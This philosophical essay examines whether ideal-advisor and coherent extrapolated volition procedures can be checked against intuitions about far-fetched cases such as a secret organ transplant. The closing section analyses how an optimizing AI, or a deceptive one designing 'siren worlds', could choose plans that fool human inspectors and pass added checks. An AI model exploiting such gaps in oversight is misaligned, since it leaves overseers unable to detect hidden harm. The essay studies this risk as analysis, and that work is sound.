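# Can an ideal-advisor or extrapolated-volition procedure be checked against moral intuitions about unrealistic cases?

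## Ideal advisors, extrapolated volition and the problem of testing them

Some moral theories explain what is good or right by what people would want or judge under better conditions, usually with more information, sounder reasoning and less bias. Ordinary mistakes show why the idea is attractive. A woman about to drink bleach that she mistakes for water does, in one sense, want to drink it, but nobody who knew what was in the glass would think they were doing her good by helping her drink it. If she knew, she would put it down. Loeb (1995) remarks that when a person's desires change as they learn more, the later desire seems to be progress, and the fuller information seems to be responsible for that progress.

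An extrapolation procedure is any method that works out what people would want or judge under such conditions, and its verdict is what it concludes about a particular case. A philosopher can carry out a rough version in thought, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that a computer program should do it instead. Either way, the natural way to decide whether to believe the verdicts is to compare them with what people already think about right and wrong. This check becomes awkward when the verdicts match people's judgments about ordinary situations but contradict their judgments about strange ones.

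### Observer, advisor and CEV

An ideal observer is an imagined judge, informed and impartial, whose reactions determine or reveal what is morally right. David Hume and Adam Smith worked with early forms of the idea in the eighteenth century, and the American philosopher Roderick Firth gave it its best-known modern form in 1952. On Firth's analysis, which Ben-Moshe uses as a contrast in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, a moral statement about an act means that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer considers a description of the act and its circumstances, then approves or disapproves. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how things are for everyone involved, has no personal stake, is calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The limit to non-moral facts matters because, as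 Taliaferro (2005) explains in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, it would be circular to define rightness by appeal to a judge who already knew the moral facts. Firth conceded that any plausible description of his observer would be "a partial description of God".

An ideal advisor is an improved version of a particular person, and the theory covers only what is good for that person. Richard Brandt, in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, counted a desire as rational if it would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts and to logic, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton, in the 1986 article *Moral Realism*, takes an actual person, A, and imagines a version, A+, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take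 A's place. What A+ wants for itself would be a poor guide, since A+ has no use for a map or a medical test. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy clear fluids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. The procedure therefore starts from facts about a person, idealizes that person's knowledge and means-end reasoning, and produces a ranking of what is better and worse for that person. It does not yet rank acts as right or wrong. As Loeb notes, Railton builds his account of moral rightness on top of his account of a person's good.

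Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to everyone at once. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. The AI would work from its own knowledge and a model of people's minds, perhaps taken from complete readouts of their brains. In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. The idealization goes well beyond correcting such factual errors. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, though he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. With his hatred reduced, as he would wish it to be, Fred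 would repudiate the plan, so CEV leaves it out of what he wants.

The word "coherent" refers to the step from individuals to humanity. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of preferences to count as well as numbers, so a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people could offset a weak and confused one held by 60%. Where extrapolated people would still disagree, the AI should mostly leave the matter alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example of an AI that stops people from being destroyed, because nearly everyone would want that, but stays out of the choice of pizza toppings. CEV also differs from the other two procedures in its output. Yudkowsky presented it as a starting point, a way to find out what kind of AI or set of rules humanity would want to run next, not as a way to judge single acts.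 To test it on a case, someone would have to ask whether people, extrapolated in this way, would agree in condemning the act.

Philosophers disagree about whether the verdict of an ideal-advisor or extrapolated-volition procedure makes something good or right (the defining reading) or is only fallible evidence that it is (the detecting reading). On either reading, people can compare the procedure's verdicts with their own judgments.

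### Why the comparison is hard

When the procedure exists only in thought, it is difficult to get a verdict that is independent of one's own opinions. Critics of ideal observer theories have long objected that people cannot know how an all-knowing judge would react. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that people don't need to occupy the observer's standpoint, only to predict its reactions reliably, just as a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. A person can point out that a case involves torture and expect this to produce a negative reaction in the observer, "just as it does in us". Ben-Moshe doubts that such replies fully succeed and prefers a more modest observer, built from the ways actual people judge one another and correct their biases.

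Kawall may well be right that the predictions are often reliable. But his torture example also shows that they come from people's own moral judgments. Someone who thinks torture is wrong will predict that the ideal observer disapproves of it, so it is no surprise that the prediction agrees with the judgment. A program that carried out the extrapolation on its own might return a verdict that nobody had predicted and hardly anybody liked. Comparing verdicts with intuitions is a test the procedure could fail only if the verdicts are produced in this way.

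Railton expected his theory to have some unwelcome results. A person might be so constituted that he has an objective interest in something cruel or philistine, and an ideal advisor would have to say so. Railton thought it wishful thinking to insist that such an end could never be part of anyone's good, and he preferred to call it morally bad or aesthetically worthless. His reply works because a person's good differs from moral rightness, so the theory and the distaste can both be correct. It doesn't help when the procedure's verdict is about what is morally right.

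Yudkowsky faced the same problem when he asked whether programmers should look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts on it. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and say only whether to proceed or stop. But a good outcome might also horrify the judge. Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from much of the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV program, look at the result, and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in combat. If they override the program, they lock in their own error. But if they refuse to look and the program has a fault, the AI turns their world into paperclips. One would expect people to be horrified by the output of a broken procedure, and also by the output of a working one that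 had corrected for their prejudices.

### Intuitions, cases and reflective equilibrium

The human judgments in the comparison are mostly moral intuitions, which are judgments about a case or a principle that seem true without any inference from other beliefs. Most people who hear of a court that knowingly convicts an innocent man to calm a mob think at once, without consulting a theory, that the court has done wrong. An example of an intuition about a principle is that a person's skin color makes no difference to how much their pain matters. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave special weight to what he called considered judgments, which people make calmly, knowing the relevant facts and having no stake in the answer.

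A realistic case is the kind that people face or could soon face, with the usual uncertainty and side effects. For example, a doctor has one intensive-care bed and two patients, and can only guess how each would do without it. A far-fetched case either could not occur in practice or stipulates away the uncertainty and side effects that real cases always have. In a well-known example, a bystander on a footbridge can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. The setting is ordinary, but the case is far-fetched because the bystander is certain that the man's body will stop the trolley and that nothing else will. Philosophers use such cases constantly, but they disagree about whether the cases are fair tests of anything.

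Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how people do this with rules of logic, giving up a rule if it allows an inference they cannot accept, and giving up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Rawls named the idea and applied it to ethics. Suppose someone believes that breaking a promise is always wrong, and also that a man on his way to a promised lunch should stop to pull a child out of a river. She cannot keep both beliefs, and will probably weaken the principle to allow for emergencies. People can also keep the principle and change their judgment about the case. A man who sees nothing wrong in reading his wife's messages, but thinks everyone is entitled to privacy, may look for a relevant difference between his wife and everyone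 else, fail to find one, and change his mind about the messages.

Reflective equilibrium is wide when a person adjusts her background theories along with her principles and her judgments about cases, a version Norman Daniels developed in an influential 1979 paper. Someone working out her views on punishment this way would also consider the evidence on whether punishment deters crime, and perhaps her views on free will. Neither principles nor judgments about cases automatically take priority. When they conflict, which one she should revise depends on how well each fits with everything else she has reason to believe.

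### The secret transplant

An invented example makes the problem definite. Nobody has built the program in it, and all of its numbers are made up.

Suppose a team builds a program that takes a description of an act and works out what informed and impartial people would judge about it after long reflection. Here, "approve" and "condemn" mean only that the program returns the verdict that the act is right or wrong. The team collects 200 realistic cases. In one, a nurse must decide whether to report a friend's mistake with a dose. In another, a man has promised his savings to his brother and then learns that his daughter needs an operation. For each case, the team finds out what people think once they have had time and the facts, and compares their answer with the program's verdict. The two agree in all 200 cases.

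The team then gives the program one more case. A surgeon has five patients who will each die without a new organ, and a healthy visitor to the hospital has organs that suit all five. The surgeon can kill the visitor and transplant the organs. The transplants are certain to succeed, nobody else will ever know what happened, and nobody's later behavior will change, including the surgeon's. These stipulations are meant to remove every bad consequence except the visitor's death. Judith Jarvis Thomson made a version of this story famous in the 1970s. The program approves the killing in this secret transplant case, but nearly everyone the team asks condemns it.

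The 200 cases included a realistic version of the same story, in which the transplants might fail, an investigator might find out, and people who heard about it might stop trusting hospitals and stay away when they were ill. The program classified the killing in that version as wrong, and the people also judged it wrong. Removing the risks and side effects reversed the program's verdict but did not change the people's.

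Someone who learns of this clash could respond in four ways:

1. Reject the program. Its approval of the killing shows that something is wrong with it, and people should stop relying on its verdicts, perhaps including the ones that they happened to agree with.
2. Revise the intuition. The surgeon in the case as described acts rightly, and the strong sense that he does not is a mistake. This would not license any actual surgeon to do the same, since the program condemns the realistic version.
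3. Confine the program to realistic cases. People go on using it for situations like the 200 and disregard what it returns for cases like the secret transplant.
4. Suspend judgment. The clash shows that the program or the intuition is wrong about the surgeon, and nobody yet has good enough grounds to say which.

Some of these responses are compatible. A person can confine the program while suspending judgment about the surgeon, because the first is a decision about how to use the program and the second is a state of belief. But nobody can consistently reject the program for approving of the surgeon while also revising the intuition that he acts wrongly.

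## What would count as an error by the procedure

Defenders of extrapolation procedures have two quite different uses in mind for the program's verdicts, and whether the clash over the surgeon shows an error in the program depends partly on the use.

On the detecting reading, the surgeon's act is right or wrong whatever the procedure concludes. The procedure is a fallible way of finding out which, much as a thermometer is a fallible way of finding out the temperature of water. The part of CEV that extrapolates a single person's wishes makes most sense on this reading. It gives an AI a reasonably accurate idea of what that person values, which is enough for the AI to choose a sensible next step.

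On the defining reading, an act is right because the procedure, done properly, would end in approval, and there is no separate fact of rightness for the procedure to detect. Ideal-advisor theories usually work this way. Railton claims that A's good consists in what A+, A's idealized self, would want A to want, not that A+ is good at noticing what is good for A. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) draws the same distinction for subjectivism about well-being, the view that a person's desires settle what is good for her. For a subjectivist, the right sort of desire makes a thing good for her and is not merely a reliable sign that it is.

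The team's program can be wrong on either reading. Even if rightness just is the approval of informed and impartial judges, a program with a bug may return approval where those judges would condemn. The readings differ about a procedure that is carried out perfectly. On the detecting reading, it could still be wrong about the surgeon, just as a thermometer in perfect working order could be of a type that reads badly near boiling point. The defining reading rules out such an error, provided that this procedure is the one that defines rightness.

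That proviso matters because a definition can be false. Suppose the surgeon acts wrongly and the ideal judges would approve of him. Then their approval isn't what makes acts right, even in the 200 realistic cases where the verdicts happen to match. A single genuine counterexample is therefore far more damaging to a definition than to an instrument, which people can go on using where it works. A defender who replies that the surgeon must be acting rightly because the judges approve is assuming the definition in dispute. The intuition that he acts wrongly counts against the definition to the extent that the intuition is reliable.

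### Three ways to get a wrong verdict

If the program's approval of the surgeon is a mistake, the team may have specified the wrong idealization. Perhaps it asked for judges so calm that nothing horrifies them, when horror would have helped them judge the case correctly. Or the team may have specified the right idealization, but the program computed it badly. For example, the program might be supposed to simulate years of reflection but stop after a few simulated hours because its answers to easy cases have stopped changing. Or the team may have fed in false information about people. If its questionnaire asked how many lives people would save but never asked about trust, the simulated judges might hardly care that the surgeon betrays someone who walked into his hospital.

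Running the program again on the same inputs is the easiest check, but also the weakest. If the simulated reflection involves chance and the program approves of the surgeon in six runs out of ten, the team learns that the verdict is unstable. But rerunning the program won't reveal a misplaced line of code that drops the visitor from the calculation, because the error will occur in every run.

Repeating the procedure with a new sample of people tests its inputs. If a second thousand people, chosen in the same way, lead to a different verdict, the first thousand may have been unusual, or people may just differ, in which case neither sample is at fault. But if both groups fill in the same biased questionnaire, they will reproduce the same distortion, and their agreement will look like strong evidence for the verdict.

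Inspection can find more errors. Programmers can compare the code with the specification, and psychologists can compare the model of a person with that person's choices. With enough patience, they could establish that the program does exactly what the team asked for, but not whether the team asked for the right thing. For example, a programmer can confirm that the program follows the instruction that the judges feel no horror, but she can't learn from the code whether a good judge feels horror. She would have to argue about ethics, and the obvious evidence to use is what people think about cases like the surgeon's.

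### How much the judge should know

Information seems the safest thing to include in a specification, since an advisor who mistakes bleach for water could give dangerous advice. Full-information accounts of well-being ask for an advisor who knows everything relevant, including what each of the person's possible lives would be like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one of them, moral considerations aside, then that one is better for her.

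Sobel still thinks informed-desire accounts are the most plausible available, but in 1994 he published one of the best-known criticisms of the full-information kind. To know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, an advisor would have to experience them all, but she couldn't experience the later ones as somebody who had never kissed anyone. Whole lives raise the same problem. Even if the advisor forgot each life before living the next and recovered all the memories at the end, remembering a life of simple faith after a hundred lives of doubt would not be much like living it. Sobel thought the process might also drive the advisor mad. He also thought that an advisor used to that much knowledge and experience might judge the ordinary person better off dead, much as someone might think he would be better off dead after a severe brain injury.

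Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument premise by premise and finds that it depends on a demand that the judge never err. Without that demand, imperfect memories of other lives only make an advisor imperfect. Gwern adds that no moral theory could meet the same demand. For example, a bomb might be set to destroy a planet if a certain computer program ever stops running. No method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so anyone who cares about consequences could face a question about the bomb that they cannot answer.

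This seems right if the procedure is meant to detect what is good for a person, but it is much harder to accept if the procedure is meant to define it. If a person's good is whatever her advisor wants for her, the advisor can't be mistaken about it, and a distorted memory of one life changes what is good for her. A defender of the definition can still accept some vagueness. One reader of Gwern's essay points out that a good definition of baldness doesn't settle whether some people are bald, and suggests that if some well-informed advisors prefer one life and others prefer another, the two lives may not be comparable.

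The other objections also have partial answers. A program could simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and let them vote and bargain, so that no single version has to live every life. The team would have to choose the voters carefully, because if most possible versions are mad, a random selection would probably give the mad a majority. If an advisor thinks ordinary life is not worth living, the team could require it to predict how the ordinary person will experience her own life instead of measuring how far that life falls short of the advisor's.

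Sobel worried more generally that full information removes limitations that help shape how people value things. Murphy (1999) compares this worry with the complaint that the people in Rawls's imagined choice of social rules are too abstract to choose anything. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, develops a related criticism of the hope for a "birds-eye point of view" on all of one's possible lives. Norlin's (1995) review of her article illustrates the criticism with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone who chooses obtuseness will lose the sensibility that would have let her appreciate the alternative, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would adapt so completely to each that it would have no personality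 of its own on which to base a preference.

Rosati also doubts that the advisor's wishes have any authority over the actual person. A man might freely tell his friends their faults. His advisor needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and once the advisor has it, he wants the man to stop. But the man himself has no empathy and doesn't see why he should care. Norlin compares him to a man who hates chocolate, who need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants it. Norlin replies that Rosati shows the ideal advisor to be puzzling but not impossible, and that her arguments don't affect any theory on which the advisor knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. The tactless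 man may wish he were kinder, in which case the advisor's wishes are less foreign to him.

The same doubts apply to the team's judges. Suppose each of them knows what it is like to be the visitor and each of the five patients. Having in effect lived all six lives, a judge may no longer see much difference between dying of kidney failure and being killed by one's doctor. We can't tell from the amount of information alone whether the judge has seen past a human prejudice or the idealization has destroyed something that a good judge needs.

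### Why idealize at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what reason anyone has to improve people's responses before relying on them. He compares this to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch's reading, and a charged battery helps the reading match the time. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery would be harmless, since any reading would be correct. Someone who uses people's responses to detect what is good therefore has an excellent reason to idealize them, but someone who thinks the responses create the good does not have that reason. Enoch suspects that she idealizes because people's actual desires give embarrassing results. If so, her theory matches intuitions because she adjusted it to match them.

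Sobel replies that idealization corrects the person's picture of her options. A careful tester who wants to find out which ice cream someone likes best makes her clean her palate between flavors, checks that she is equally hungry each time, and changes the order. These precautions help her taste each flavor accurately, and the tester can take them without knowing which flavor will win or believing in any fact about her favorite apart from what she ends up liking. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, but would be miserable with him, wants the marriage as she imagines it, not as it would be. Sobel adds that nobody who wanted to rig a theory would choose full information, because it is so hard to tell what a fully informed person would want.

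In a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch returned to the point that these philosophers privilege some of our actual responses and rarely count them all. He had already conceded in 2005 that his objection does not apply to people who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.

Sobel's answer is persuasive within its limits, and the team can use it to test each part of its specification by asking whether that condition gives the judges a more accurate picture of what they are judging. Information and a vivid imagination meet this test. Impartiality doesn't obviously meet it, since a mother may have a perfectly accurate picture of two drowning children and still prefer to save her own. Sobel was defending an account of what is good for a person, which doesn't need impartiality, whereas the team's program is about right and wrong. If the team makes the judges impartial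 only because the verdicts look better that way, then it has built in some of the agreement on the 200 cases.

### Too many ideal judges

Even a well-motivated idealization may fail to pick out a single judge. Imagine two copies of a nurse. One cares for dying patients for twenty years and then studies economics for twenty, and the other does the same in reverse order. They end up knowing the same facts, but they may well disagree about the surgeon, and those facts don't settle which copy is ideal.

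The team could let Ana choose how she is idealized, but she may have no settled view, or several that conflict. And if her present choice is final, the procedure treats one of her present judgments as beyond correction, when its purpose was to correct them. So perhaps an idealized Ana should choose, but then the team needs to know how to idealize her for that purpose. Requiring her to approve of the process she went through barely helps, because an effective cult also produces people who are grateful for their training. There is also no natural place to stop. If the team specifies a century of reflection, someone can ask whether Ana would have found a mistake in the second century.

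All of this makes it hard to claim that one extrapolation is *the* standard of right and wrong. It matters less to someone who only wants a better judge than the people currently available. The candidate judges may agree about a great deal, just as people who disagree about where baldness begins still agree about most cases. Ana could also change in small steps, approving each one before the next, although a long series of them can still lead to a result she would have rejected if offered it in one step.

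The team could test its specification by running the secret transplant case on fifty reasonable versions, including the original, that vary the order of study, the length of reflection and how strongly the judges feel things. If 48 of the simulated panels condemn the surgeon and the original is one of the two that approve, its approval probably comes from a quirk in its setup. If all fifty approve, the team can rule out many such quirks, but not a mistake common to all fifty. The team also needs some moral judgment to decide which versions are reasonable.

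A more radical view is that such a test has nothing to find, because people's disagreements don't hide a common goal that enough reflection would uncover. On this view, communities work out norms that let people with different aims live together, and what is appropriate in a hospital may be inappropriate in a family or a court. An extrapolation of all humanity would then have no fact to measure, accurately or inaccurately. Someone who accepts this can still extrapolate one person's wishes, or ask which norms a community would keep if its members understood their effects. But she has no reason to believe that a verdict extrapolated from all humanity overrides the norms people actually share, such as the norm against doctors killing their visitors, which is about as widely shared as any.

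### Predicting an ideal judge's reaction

To show that the procedure has made an error, people need some independent idea of what the ideal judges would think. Kawall argues that they often have one. Critics worry that an all-knowing observer's reaction to a white lie might depend on something as remote as the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall answers that the mere possibility is no reason to take this seriously, and that knowledge does not require certainty. He also recommends looking at admirable people, such as Dorothy Day, who helped to found the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York during the Depression. She knew a great deal about poverty and took the suffering of others seriously, and facts about distant planets played no part in her commitments. Anyone who thinks that such a person would reverse her commitments if she knew more needs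 to explain what she would learn.

Kawall accepts that people will sometimes be unable to predict the observer, chiefly because they can't foresee an act's remote effects or see into other people's motives. The secret transplant case is in one respect easier than a real one, since its description includes all the effects. But we have less evidence from admirable people about such a case. Day spent decades dealing with hunger, eviction and war, but never had to decide whether to kill one healthy person in perfect secrecy to save five, so her life is better evidence of what an ideal observer would think of a soup kitchen than of what one would think of the surgeon.

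Still, it is fair to ask the team for the account Kawall demands. The people who condemn the surgeon already know that five patients will live, that the transplants will work and that nobody will find out. If the simulated judges approve, the team should be able to identify a fact the judges appreciate and ordinary people miss, or a bias ordinary people have and the judges lack. If it can't, a fault in the program is a plausible explanation for the approval.

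### Asking the people the program came from

The team could also show the program's verdicts to the people whose values went into it. Like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, these people may recoil from good verdicts as well as bad ones, so the team should expect some objections even if the program works. But if the team attributes every objection to prejudice, this check can't detect a broken program.

In outline, the test has four steps:

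1. The team extracts a set of values from a group of people.
2. It works out what a program guided by those values would do in various situations, and seals the predictions.
3. The people decide for themselves what to do in those situations. Then they see the predictions and report whether they endorse them.
4. The team decides whether to rely on the program.

The third step contains two tests, and they check different things. If the sealed predictions match people's decisions, the program has an accurate model of those people, mistakes included. That is good evidence against false inputs and sloppy computation. It is no evidence that the idealization corrects anything, since a program that matched every decision would have corrected nothing. Endorsement bears on the idealization, because people can endorse a choice they would not have made. (Neither result guarantees that an AI acting on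 these values in the real world would behave as it did on paper.)

The trouble starts at the fourth step. Suppose 100 people see the verdicts. Forty-five are delighted, twenty-five are uneasy but assume the computer knows better, ten want small changes, fifteen are appalled, and five have no opinion. The program passes with 75 if the team counts everyone who doesn't object, but falls short of a majority if the team counts only those who are delighted.

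There is a good case for not counting the 25 who deferred, since they reported their opinion of computers and would have deferred to a faulty program too. But demanding enthusiasm from everyone is too strict. The further the program's reflection goes beyond people's current views, the more of their errors it can remove, and the stranger its results are likely to look to them. One answer is that people can often recognize good ideas they would have struggled to think of. Marrying for love, for example, did not need much defending once people had seen it done. That is true of some moral improvements, but people tend to be less receptive to ideas that require giving up something they hold sacred.

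Until the program has earned trust in some other way, such as through independent support for the theory behind it, people's reactions are most of the evidence the team has about whether it makes mistakes. The team could ignore those reactions if it knew that the program understood people's values better than they do, just as a drowsy passenger can leave the driving to a self-driving car that drives better than he does. But people trust such a car because they have counted its crashes, and anyone can recognize a crash without consulting the car. The only moral errors the team can count are the ones that people recognize as errors.

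A more sensible approach is to test the excuses against evidence. Before showing anyone the verdicts, the team writes down which clashes it expects and why. If it expects prejudice to make people misjudge cases involving foreigners, the clashes should cluster in those cases, and people who score highest on a separate measure of prejudice should object the most. An excuse that the team invents after seeing the clash, and that predicts nothing else, should count for very little. In the surgeon case, the team would have to name the distortion that makes people condemn him and show that it affects their judgment.

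The team should also give people time and an explanation, because first reactions may come from misreading the case or from embarrassment at disagreeing with someone nearby. Reflection can remove some of that. But an explanation can also wear people down, and the team has written it. To guard against this, the team could give some of the group an equally polished argument for a verdict that the program did not return. If 30 in 100 people come to accept the program's real verdicts and 30 in 100 come to accept the sham ones, the explanations persuade people regardless of the verdict. If the figures are 30 and 5, the real explanations are probably showing people something they can recognize. It would be further evidence of this if people kept their new opinion a month later, after talking to friends who disagreed.

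Considered reactions have another advantage over first ones in this case, because the program's verdict about the surgeon is a prediction of where long reflection would lead. A person who thinks about the case for a week, checks her facts and listens to the other side has done a small part of that reflection. She is still far from the ideal, but the direction in which she and others change their minds is evidence of where the full process would end. If people condemn the surgeon at first but grow less sure with each week of careful thought, the program's prediction may be right. If they understand the argument for killing the visitor better each week and condemn the killing more firmly, the prediction is more likely wrong.

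## What agreement on realistic cases shows

People's reactions are evidence about the program, and so is its record of matching their judgments in all 200 realistic cases. How well that record supports the conclusion that the program is probably right about the surgeon too depends on which other programs would also have matched all 200.

### Two programs with one record

Suppose the team's program uses points to judge a surgeon who kills one patient to save five. It adds four points, one for each life saved on balance, and subtracts one for the killing. It also subtracts 100 times r, where r is the chance that somebody finds out, because people who hear of the killing will stop trusting hospitals. It approves if the total is above zero. Call this program R, for risk. Another team builds program K, for killing, which is the same except that it ignores the risk of discovery and subtracts nine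 points for the killing instead of one.

- Program R: 4 − 1 − 100r
- Program K: 4 − 9

Suppose also that no surgeon in a real hospital could get the risk below 5%. R's total is −2 at a 5% risk and lower at any higher risk, and K's total is always −5, so both programs condemn every realistic killing of this kind. But in the secret transplant case the risk r is zero, so R's total rises to +3 and R approves the killing, while K still condemns it.

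A team that saw only verdicts on realistic cases could never tell which of these programs it had. Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on that hypothesis, and 200 matches are exactly as likely from R as from K. Someone who thought K twice as probable as R before the test should still think so after any number of matches. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a general version for tests of AI systems. If two hypotheses about a system's values predict the same distribution of test results, no rule for interpreting those results can tell them apart, no matter how much their predictions differ outside the test.

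The matches still rule out many programs. The team would immediately catch one that only counted lives, because it would approve of the realistic killing too. But many others remain. If a case is just a list of ten features, each present or absent, there are 1,024 possible cases and 2^1024 ways to sort them into right and wrong. Agreement on 200 different cases leaves 2^824 of those ways, a number with 249 digits. Nearly all of them are absurd; one, for example, permits theft only when seven of the ten features are present. But dismissing them relies on something other than the 200 matches, such as a preference for simple principles.

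### How much 200 matches can rule out

The matches support a more precise conclusion if the team chose the cases at random. Suppose the team drew them from a large register of dilemmas that hospital ethics committees have faced, and that any mismatch with people's considered judgment counts as an error. If the program errs in a fraction p of the whole register, the chance of 200 matches in a row is (1 − p)^200. That is about 13% for an error rate of 1%, and just under 5% for an error rate of 1.5%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1.5%, because at any higher rate a perfect score would happen less than one time in twenty. For n cases without an error, the bound is roughly 3/n, which here is 3/200.

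Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, prove a similar result for a harder situation, in which the tester can't check each requirement exactly and has to estimate from examples. If one requirement is that the program respects a patient's refusal of treatment, the tester might try the program on several stories about refusals and count how often it fails. Suppose the team draws 200 requirements at random, tries 35 stories for each, and finds that the program's failure rate on those stories is within the permitted level for every requirement. The theorem then gives a 95% bound of about 3% on the share of requirements for which the program's real failure rate exceeds the permitted level by more than ten percentage points. This bound is twice the one for exact checks, and the test uses 35 times as many stories.

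These bounds hold only if the team finishes the program before it draws the test. If the team adjusted the program after each mismatch until all 200 cases came out right, the bound doesn't apply, because the adjustments produced the perfect score. The draws must also be independent and come from the population the team cares about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that all their guarantees are "relative to the chosen proxy distribution", meaning the population of requirements from which the tester samples. They also warn that a large collection of near-duplicates can leave important parts of a task untested.

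The secret transplant case isn't in the register, so the 1.5% bound doesn't apply to it. Adding a few such cases to the register would hardly help. Suppose one case in 10,000 is far-fetched and the program gets every one of those wrong. It will still pass a random test of 200 cases 98% of the time, because the test will rarely include one. The bound limits only the average error rate over the register, which can be very low even if the program gets every case of a rare kind wrong.

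### Moral systems at the extremes

R and K are artificial, but there is reason to think such pairs are common. Alexander (2018) observes in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* that two measurements can be closely related even when different people or countries score highest on each. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. The same is true of measures of national happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are.

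Alexander then imagines a child learning the word "happy". Her father says that a millionaire with a loving family must be happy, and her mother says that a prisoner in chronic pain must be sad. These examples are consistent with happiness being either positive emotion or satisfaction with one's life. Two people could learn different concepts this way, agree in 99.9% of cases, and never realize they meant different things.

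Alexander thinks people learn morality in much the same way. Nearly every moral system favors charity and condemns stealing from the poor, and a system sounds plausible partly because it gets such cases right. At the extremes the systems have almost nothing in common. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce, might recommend converting the whole universe into nervous tissue that feels euphoria, while a religious morality might recommend singing hymns forever. Alexander compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland before one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. He comes to prefer this comparison to the one with strength, because the man with the strongest arms at least has a good grip, while a religious believer would consider a universe of euphoric tissue an abomination rather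 than a second-best outcome.

The train-line comparison also fits the secret transplant case better. That case involves only seven people and one hospital, so its amounts are not extreme. It is unusual because it separates killing a patient from frightening everybody else, which go together in real life. Someone who formed their moral views where the two always coincided may never have had to decide how much each one matters.

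If Alexander is right, the program was likely to clash with moral intuitions about some far-fetched case even if it is quite good, so the clash should discredit it less than it first seems to. By the same reasoning, the 200 matches do little to support its verdict about the surgeon. Alexander adds that this is a problem for people who, like him, think that morality depends on what we mean by it, and that someone who believes in independent moral facts can just do whatever is actually right. That seems too generous to the believer in moral facts, because even if only one way of extending our judgments to unrealistic cases is correct, she still has to find out which, and agreement on realistic cases doesn't help her do that either.

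Defenders of CEV can reply that Alexander compares the moral systems people hold now, whereas CEV depends on what they would hold after learning more. For example, a Catholic might want a future full of worship because she thinks God wants it, while an atheist wants a future full of euphoria. They can't both be right about God, so if both learned the truth, at least one of them would have to rethink, and they might end up much closer together. There are also more general reasons to expect convergence. Human brains are very similar, and people's moral views have already converged a good deal, even though modern life is extreme compared with the environment in which humans evolved. Many of the remaining disagreements are about how people want their own lives to go, and those people can live differently.

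It's not clear how widely this reply applies. Someone who wonders whether the suffering of fish matters could learn every fact about fish and still wonder. People may also reach different views after learning the same facts, like the two copies of the nurse. The reply is most convincing about disagreements that rest on factual mistakes, such as a mistake about God. The disagreement about the surgeon doesn't seem to rest on one, since both sides accept the same facts.

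### Searching for the best outcome

So far the program has only evaluated cases that somebody gave it, and a team could avoid strange cases by never entering them. This precaution fails if an AI uses the program to choose what to do, because a search for the best option can find strange cases that nobody entered.

Suppose an AI has a million possible plans for a hospital, and the program scores each from 0 to 100. For all but ten, the score is within a point of the plan's true worth, and no plan is worth more than 90. The other ten are dreadful but score 100. If the team checks 200 plans at random, it has a 99.8% chance of seeing none of the ten. But an AI that carries out the highest-scoring of the million plans will always choose a dreadful one.

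In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong (2014) makes this argument about whole futures. He imagines an evil AI that can only design possible worlds and show them to people, who then decide whether to bring one about. It would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible when people inspect it but hides terrible suffering in places too complicated for them to check. If siren worlds are possible, Armstrong argues, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will come across them even without an evil AI.

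Armstrong accepts that good worlds may be far more common, since hiding suffering takes extra machinery, but he thinks the search has another problem. It selects the world that is best at impressing inspectors, which he calls a marketing world. People in a really happy world don't keep announcing their happiness in case somebody is watching, whereas a world full of puppets can do that all day and might well score higher. Adding a further check won't solve this, because the search will then find a world that passes that check too.

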